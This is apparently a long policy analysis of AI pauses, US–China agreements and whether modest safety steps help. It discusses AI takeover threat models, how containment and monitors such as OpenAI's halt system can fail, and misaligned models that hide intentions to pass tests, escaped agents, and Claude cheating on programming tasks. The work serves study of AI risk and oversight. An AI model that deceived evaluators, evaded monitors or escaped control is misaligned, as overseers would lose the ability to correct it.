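A 12-month pause works almost as well when the leader pauses alone as when the follower joins. The advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead.

Pauses remove less risk when takeoff lasts 36 months. The leader's best pause then begins in month 15 instead of at the start, and most of the risk that remains after a 36-month joint pause comes from the follower. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader, that risk would fall from 10 percent to 1.5 percent.

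These results depend heavily on what happens when the first country reaches top-expert-dominating AI. The table assumes that the danger from both countries then ends, for example because the winner intervenes to stop the other. If the follower's takeoff instead runs to completion, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent with a leader-only pause and 79 percent with a joint pause of 24 months. The leader's care achieves little if a careless follower later goes through the same dangerous stage. The leader can reduce this risk by sharing what it learns. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with a leader-only pause would be 47 percent instead of 94. Some of the shared findings might also help the follower build stronger models.

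The effect also depends on the kind of restraint. A cap on monthly risk and a rule that researchers must use older models both lower the risk from the leader's own AI. But when a follower is racing, the cap raises global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the rule raises it to 87 percent. Both slow the leader late in takeoff, which lets the follower pull close when the systems are most dangerous. Anthropic's waiting period is a very mild version of the older-models rule, so this is mainly a reason against making the wait much longer without an agreement with China.

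The leader can prepare without giving up any of its lead by moving computing power from customers to safety research. If it does this until safety research gets 25 percent, the global risk falls from 80 to 57 percent. But the risk barely falls if the follower remains dangerous after the leader has finished.

### How long the American lead would last

Gan based the follower's position on an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause would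 gain only around six months.

The estimate of a four-to-eight-month lead looks reasonable for late 2026, or perhaps a little high. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an October analysis from the research organisation Forethought, describes the lead in research as a few months. The 12-month catch-up time is much less certain, since no American halt has lasted long enough to test it. Gan's estimate that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress does not corroborate it, because Gan worked backwards from the project's own estimates. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

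If China's progress depends on copying American models, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that the United States might then be able to set the pace of AI development worldwide without a treaty. Its author is sure that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, borrowed something from American models. But the essay admits that the evidence for a general link between American and Chinese progress is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and that American companies have also adopted techniques from Chinese laboratories. Nobody has measured how much of a typical Chinese model comes from copying.

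American restraint would be less effective if China has stayed close for reasons other than distillation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic also blames smuggled chips and the use of American computing power in foreign data centres. Slowing American AI development would not take away that computing power. However, Anthropic favours tighter export controls, so it has a reason to emphasise China's access to chips.

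Parrack considers computing power the real American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American company therefore does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The Chinese company's own research would then run at roughly half the American pace, compared with 13 percent for the follower in Gan's analysis. When Gan assumes the two countries are more alike, a follower whose own research runs at about half the leader's pace takes 6 to 7.6 months to catch a leader that has halted. So the United States could probably halt for six months to a year, and the lower end is more likely if Chinese companies copy less than the AI Futures Project thinks.

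Theft could shorten the lead further. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights overnight, and says American companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. The risk of theft is a reason to worry about slowing down, but it is also a reason to do so. The AI Futures Project thinks that a country that slowed its model development while rapidly improving security might have a larger lead once AI became superhuman.

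### Spending the lead at home

The steps Anthropic has taken so far use up very little of this lead, since Lifland expects them to delay dangerous AI by days or weeks. He expects the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require to delay it by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up most of a lead of four to eight months if China did not slow down at all.

Amodei wants the United States to use its lead over China to develop AI more carefully, without losing that lead. Under his approach, American companies would coordinate with each other with government support, the United States would seek an understanding with China, and export controls would limit China's supply of chips. He rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project favors slowing down more than he does, and it also thinks restraint at home is worthwhile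 without a deal. It argues that China might follow because it wants safe AI too, and that American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

Amodei also hopes to influence rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

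Events since September are consistent with this. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and within weeks the White House accord with the leading AI companies recommended similar steps. But the Hugging Face incident had given everyone a reason to act, and most of the evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account. Anthropic's good influence is also hard to separate from the competitive pressure the company creates by building some of the strongest models.

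This method is likely to work less well on China, because Chinese companies mostly do not compete with Anthropic for recruits. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents the same month, so the essay did not prevent all cooperation. But China has an obvious reason to distrust a proposal to slow down when it comes with a plan to keep China behind.

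### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

A joint pause can last longer than the American lead, but each country has to be able to discover cheating in time to respond. Gan analyses this as a game. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side does not respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheat early enough, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With a probability q of timely discovery, cheating is worth

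3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

Cheating is no better for a country than keeping the agreement once q, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, reaches about 0.32. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

In Gan's model, the time available for catching a cheat shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing even while both countries hold back. A follower that begins cheating later has more computing power, so it reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. To keep the same one in three chance, inspectors have to find cheats faster, which costs more. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months.

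Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the countries from ever agreeing. If both also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because the research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The length of takeoff hardly matters, since a 36-month takeoff extends the agreement only from 18.9 months to 19.1. The agreement's length depends heavily on how evenly matched the countries are. If Parrack is right about the speed of Chinese research, an agreement at Gan's assumed cost would last 2.5 months at most.

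Gan chose the values of cooperating and cheating for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also decisive. But in the main scenario, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach top-expert-dominating AI first. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could do something important with its temporary lead.

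### Slowing for a decade or halting

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make the deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write *AI 2040*, argues that China might accept because its leaders may share American fears about losing control, and because a guaranteed tie is better for them than a race they are losing.

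Since neither country trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. The project estimates that the countries would find 98.5 percent of chips. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability together. During the pause, heavily guarded AI systems as capable as top human experts would do most of the alignment research.

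The plan lasts only about a decade because its authors expect a longer one to fail. They calculate that a country could use the hidden 1.5 percent of chips to reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make a secret project easier to hide. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

These worries resemble Gan's, but a five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. Plan A could still pass Gan's test if inspections were cheap enough, or if the two countries used their control of the chip supply to slow the growth of computing power.

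One critic, whom the AI Futures Project paid to find faults in its drafts, thinks the plan exaggerates the importance of the race. The critic expects both governments to face serious disruption from AI at home, which could make them cautious without a treaty. Treating a race as the default may also help bring one about. The critic thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic rules that already worked. About three weeks after publishing the plan, the AI Futures Project moved some way towards this position, writing that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into international coordination later.

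The same critic doubts that AI will improve as suddenly as it does in the scenario, because AI's effects on the world have so far been small compared with its test scores. A member of the project replied that speeding up AI research is a real effect, and probably the most important one. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed supports the reply, but it doesn't show how suddenly AI would transform everything else.

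Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Some models that existed in 2025 had already exceeded that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Existing AI models would remain in use.

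The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing power today. If the treaty limited only training, that limit would therefore weaken every year, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

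They accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, delay many benefits of AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the alternative is worse because they do not expect anyone to solve alignment in time. They think an agreement between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Although they support a very long halt, they also say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. The bigger problem for their plan is that, as they acknowledge, no government is yet willing to adopt it.

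### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Some critics think any deliberate slowdown mainly helps China. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint about Amodei's proposals in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues more fully that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that an authoritarian government could use it for conquest and total control at home. It also argues that every month of lead would matter for safety, because the worst situation is a close race in which both sides abandon caution for fear of losing.

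This is a serious argument for saving the lead until it is most useful, but a weaker one for never using it, because a front-runner that never slows down gets no extra time for safety from being ahead. Anthropic also wants to keep democracies in the lead, but relies mostly on their advantage in computing power.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. It is unclear how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, or why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the country that built it would not necessarily still control it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that China will be strongest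 in applying AI, for example in manufacturing. Delaying the best American models by a few weeks would make little difference in applying AI.

The more computing power a leader has to spare, the more it can slow down without losing its place. In Gan's analysis, the leader could cut capability research from half of its computing power to just under 1 percent and stay ahead, because the follower does so little research of its own. Parrack's figures imply a much higher minimum. If a Chinese company put half of its computing power into capability research, an American company with 3.5 times as much would need about 14 percent to match it. That is close to the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose, so even a cap that strict might leave the two companies advancing at about the same speed. The American company would lose this room to slow down if export controls failed, or if China pooled its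 companies' computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

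## Whether modest steps help once a catastrophic course has begun

Most of the estimates so far assume that a little more safety work removes a little more of the danger. In Gan's model, for example, each extra month of research removes the same share of the later hazard. Some critics reject this assumption because they believe AI development is already, or soon will be, on a course that ends in catastrophe, and that small steps would then change only when it happens.

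They may have any of three claims in mind:

- A misaligned system strong enough to resist correction already exists.
- The methods in use cannot align a system that strong, so more of the same does not help.
- Competition has removed the option of stopping, whatever people learn about the danger.

Any of these can be true without the others. Today's methods could be hopeless even if nobody has built a system that people cannot correct and every company could still stop. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned, but people contained them. The current dispute is therefore mainly about whether today's methods can work and whether competing companies can still stop.

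A critic would have to be very confident that the outcome is already fixed to dismiss small steps as worthless. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it is fixed, and a step would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if it is still open. The step still lowers the risk by 1.2 points on average.

### Driving slowly through fog

Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing a car in fog from 90 km/h to only 85. At that speed, the car would reach an edge 10 kilometres away just 24 seconds later.

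It matters more whether the driver can brake in time. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. Slowing to 85 is therefore enough if the driver can see 65 metres ahead, but not if visibility is only 40 metres, when slowing to 50 would work. In Häggström's fog people can hardly see their own hands, so they couldn't stop in time even from a brisk walk.

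The comparison to driving in fog is therefore a good argument against small steps only if dangerous AI gives almost no warning. It also leaves out people's efforts to detect danger earlier during development, through safety research and better monitoring, both of which take time.

Häggström's complaint about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a similar gap. He calculates a total delay of 84 days, but thinks that may be far too generous. He writes that he would normally be delighted to have that much extra life, but that Amodei could also give up the project altogether. Häggström treats the 84 days purely as extra time before a likely catastrophe, as if nothing people learned in them could change the outcome. That is reasonable only if alignment is out of reach.

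Häggström also objects that Amodei wants waits of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them unless competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it. By that principle a 14-day wait is better than none, and his complaint is that Anthropic could do far more. He supports a position known as "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness matters as much as stopping, because the race would continue without Anthropic unless its example persuaded other companies or governments to act.

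### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument that today's methods will fail. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into Before and After, a distinction that readers debated at length under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the alignment researcher Boaz Barak. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to prevent people from changing its goals. After, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. The argument then goes as follows:

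1. Researchers can safely experiment only on AI that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong.
2. An AI that weak, if it reasons well, knows that it cannot take over. It may therefore behave well whatever its goals are.
3. The first AI that could take over has an option that no earlier AI had. The researchers' methods have to work in a situation where nobody has tested them.
4. If the methods fail, nobody survives to try again.

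Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion. He also describes the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment on Earth and understood the physics very well, but still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth could fully reproduce.

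Yudkowsky allows that people may learn something from weaker AI, but claims they will not learn enough. His argument does not assume a sudden takeoff. A gradual process can still end in failure, as it did when NASA lost a probe that had travelled gradually to Mars.

Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War and Germany bypassed in 1940. France had no second chance, but a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Germany had none either, and the German plan worked.

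The argument therefore needs the further premise that conditions change so much between Before and After, and people understand AI so poorly, that methods which worked earlier will almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky thinks this is obvious, since physicists understood space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. That is a strong reason to expect trouble, but it does not show that failure is almost certain. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

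### Whether the lessons carry over

Barak doubts there will be a single decisive moment. He expects each generation of models to be somewhat more capable than the last and do somewhat more important work. If alignment were failing, people would see larger and larger failures well before one could kill everyone. Barak finds it highly unlikely that models would hide their intentions perfectly for generations while still making mistakes at other tasks. If humanity lost, it would have "had many shots and missed them all". He concedes that people might explain the failures away.

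His critics reply that people would fix the failures they could see and might miss the one that mattered. For example, a model's reasoning might include one brief thought that it could not take over yet, and the company's monitors might overlook it. Nobody could be sure beforehand that the monitors would catch such a thought in a model that could take over, because it is hard to test them with a convincing fake opportunity.

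Both sides accept that people can learn something from weaker systems, so they mostly disagree about how much of it carries over to stronger ones. Neither an analogy with a space probe nor a smooth graph of AI capabilities can settle that.

Good behaviour by present systems is weak evidence about much stronger ones, because passing a safety test means less as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its new model is secretly misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass its safety tests 99 percent of the time. If a misaligned model is bad at hiding this and would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 17 percent. But if a misaligned model is good enough at hiding it to pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 49 percent.

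Stronger models can also have faults that weaker ones lack. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes a rigorous version of these arguments as an aspiration, partly because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

The calculation also supports testing early. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks has argued that models may start to deceive people before they can do it well. If so, companies have a period when tests are still informative, and modest testing then could be more useful than extensive testing later.

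### How superintelligence could plausibly turn out aligned

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that an AI takeover is plausible but that putting the chance above 98 percent is unjustified, and that the book's arguments are compatible with anything from 10 to 90 percent.

The more ambitious of the essay's two stories resembles Jan Leike's plan to have trustworthy AI research agents align their successors. Developers might run 10,000 of these agents at ten times human speed. Each generation would align only a slightly more capable one, so neither humans nor AIs would have to align a system vastly smarter than themselves.

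The other story starts with AI that is only partly aligned. Suppose developers can trust an agent with research tasks that would take a person 12 months. They ask it to build an agent they can trust with 24-month tasks, then ask the new agent to build one they can trust with still harder work. The first agents only have to follow instructions on tasks much like those in their training, even if they would not be safe with unlimited power.

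Both stories depend on the first agents not already scheming and on trust surviving every handover. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten in a row would be about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be about 90 percent. The author hopes for better odds because each generation might repair some of the previous one's faults.

One critic answered that the first step assumes a solution to alignment, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. People can catch that kind of cheating fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or just better at evading oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the book that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with it. The author replies that trustworthy one-year research agents would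 be enough, and that many of them together could outperform any single genius.

This seems to me a plausible path, though far from a safe one.

It also gives modest preparation the specific purpose of making the first research agents trustworthy and checking their work while people can still follow it.

### Whether good choices are enough

Amodei argues that the risk depends on people's choices, and he expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would mean more if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it.

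Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which competent work and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He agrees that carelessness can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that the same approach will work for superintelligence.

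The criticism is fair. Yudkowsky could also accept that the risk depends on people's choices, because declining to build superintelligence is a choice. Amodei needs the stronger claim that people can keep building it and make the risk very small by being careful.

Careful work can sometimes keep a catastrophic course from starting. If two weeks of testing show that a model is misaligned, its developer can withdraw it before it helps build a successor. The same testing would achieve very little after that successor had escaped.

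### If a system can already resist correction

Once a misaligned system can resist correction, more alignment research on weaker models comes too late to change it. Delaying the next model or improving training data does not help either. The useful preparations are limits on what the existing system can do, which people have to put in place beforehand.

OpenAI's safeguards are a partial example. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

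OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds and also tracks work across the company's research computers. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. This shutdown is meant to address a problem that Yudkowsky illustrates with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake.

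The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to halt a job. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for 2.5 hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now halts a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay for internet access, but not for misbehaviour that is harder to recognise.

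A halt system also cannot stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers. Isolation ends when employees start using a model for ordinary work, because it can then access the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI still monitors everything the model does at that stage, but depends more on the model's alignment.

OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible precaution, but a stronger model might find a weakness that these teams missed, and a misaligned model might not report what it found. Successful containment today is therefore weak evidence that much stronger systems can be contained, for much the same reason that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they will behave.

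If a system escapes, hardened infrastructure could limit how much it takes over. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that AI currently gives defenders a brief advantage, and recommends that governments and companies use it to fix insecure software and weak access controls. This work would also protect against criminals, so it would be useful even if no AI ever escaped.

Other AI systems might help with the defence, as Amodei hopes, but only if people can trust them. Yudkowsky expects that several superintelligences nobody knew how to align would reach an agreement that left humanity out. He would also expect a true superintelligence to get past the other defences. Those defences have a better chance against a system that can outwit one company but not many companies and governments working together.

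### If the methods cannot work

If today's methods can never align a superintelligence, using them more achieves almost nothing. Extra training examples might remove visible faults but leave the dangerous ones, and this could make matters worse by reassuring people.

Containment, security and the ability to halt a system would still matter because they do not require the system to be aligned. They could let people use weaker models while refusing to build stronger ones. Strong security would also keep thieves from continuing the work after its developers stopped.

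The most valuable preparation would help people recognise that the methods were failing. Yudkowsky argues that good engineers know which projects are far beyond them and do not attempt them. Independent evaluators could help companies judge when a project is beyond them, especially if the companies agreed beforehand which results would make them stop.

Extra time would also help if researchers used it to find different methods, such as better interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a model. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay hopes that such tools could catch an otherwise fatal error while it can still be corrected.

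A commenter on *The Problem*, which states the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, estimates that three years of working with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence would cut the risk of a takeover to about a third, for example from 75 percent to 25 percent. This is only one person's judgment, and three years is much longer than the delays companies have adopted. But the estimate shows that someone can take the danger very seriously and still think more time would change the outcome.

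### If nobody is able to stop

The claim that competition prevents AI companies from stopping is strongest when any company that stops will lose its place to one at least as dangerous, and no government will intervene. The strictest version, that no company can ever hold back, is false, since both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training in 2026. These pauses are weak evidence about whether a company could stop for two years while its rivals caught up.

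If stopping is impossible, a front-runner gains little from pausing voluntarily for so long that it loses the lead. Promises that lapse as soon as a rival gets close are not much better. Security is still valuable because it makes the lead harder to steal, and sharing safety findings with rivals also helps. Hardened infrastructure helps regardless of who builds the dangerous system.

Modest steps could also restore the option of stopping. A government that wanted to halt frontier training in 2028 would need auditors who understood the companies, reliable records of computing power, and a way to check that training had stopped, and it could not create all of these in a week.

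Small steps may instead replace larger ones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example encourages other companies to adopt its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate, and to race towards superintelligence. If a 14-day wait satisfied the public and legislators, it could make a longer one less likely. The case for small steps as groundwork is therefore stronger for steps that leave something lasting, such as a trained inspectorate, than for a temporary delay.

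### How to tell a sharp edge from a slope

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes the point of no return as a control problem in which people lose when a system drifts off course faster than they can correct it. This can happen at a sharp threshold or gradually, depending on whether correction gets harder as the problem grows.

To illustrate, let x be the share of the world's AI computing power that misaligned systems control. Suppose they expand it at a monthly rate g, and people win it back at a rate c × (1 − x), which falls as people control less. Then

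dx/dt = x × [g − c × (1 − x)]

and the point of no return is

x* = 1 − g/c

If g is 10 percent a month and c is 20 percent, people recover as long as misaligned systems control less than half of the computing power. Above half, the systems' share keeps growing. Raising c modestly, to 22 percent, moves the point of no return to about 55 percent, so people could recover if the systems' share were 52 percent but not if it were 60. If people's ability to respond did not weaken as that share grew, they could recover from any position short of total loss as long as c was larger than g.

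Nobody can measure these quantities yet, but companies could record how long they take to detect, stop and undo each incident. If those times gradually lengthened as models improved, that would suggest people were slowly losing the ability to correct them. If models began to tamper with their monitors or the systems for halting them, that would be a sign that people could lose this ability suddenly, because the models would be attacking it directly.

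Researchers could also apply one safety method, unchanged, to successive generations of models. If it fixed 90 percent of a fault in one generation, 80 percent in the next and 70 percent in the one after, people would have some warning that it was becoming less effective. A method that worked equally well for several generations and then suddenly failed would support Yudkowsky's view.

A drop in visible failures is harder to interpret, since it could mean better alignment or better concealment. In the debate under Barak's essay, one participant said that near-zero failure rates on safety tests would be encouraging. Another warned that researchers who concentrate on lowering the rate may mistake a lower rate for progress on the underlying problem. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant a known fault in increasingly capable models, train the models to hide it, and ask auditors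 who don't know what it is to find it. If the auditors' success rate dropped sharply at some level of capability, clean test results above that level would be weak evidence of alignment.

The length of pauses may be the most useful sign of whether competing companies can still stop. They are losing that option if they restart early whenever a rival gains ground, but they still have it if pauses grow longer and more companies join them.
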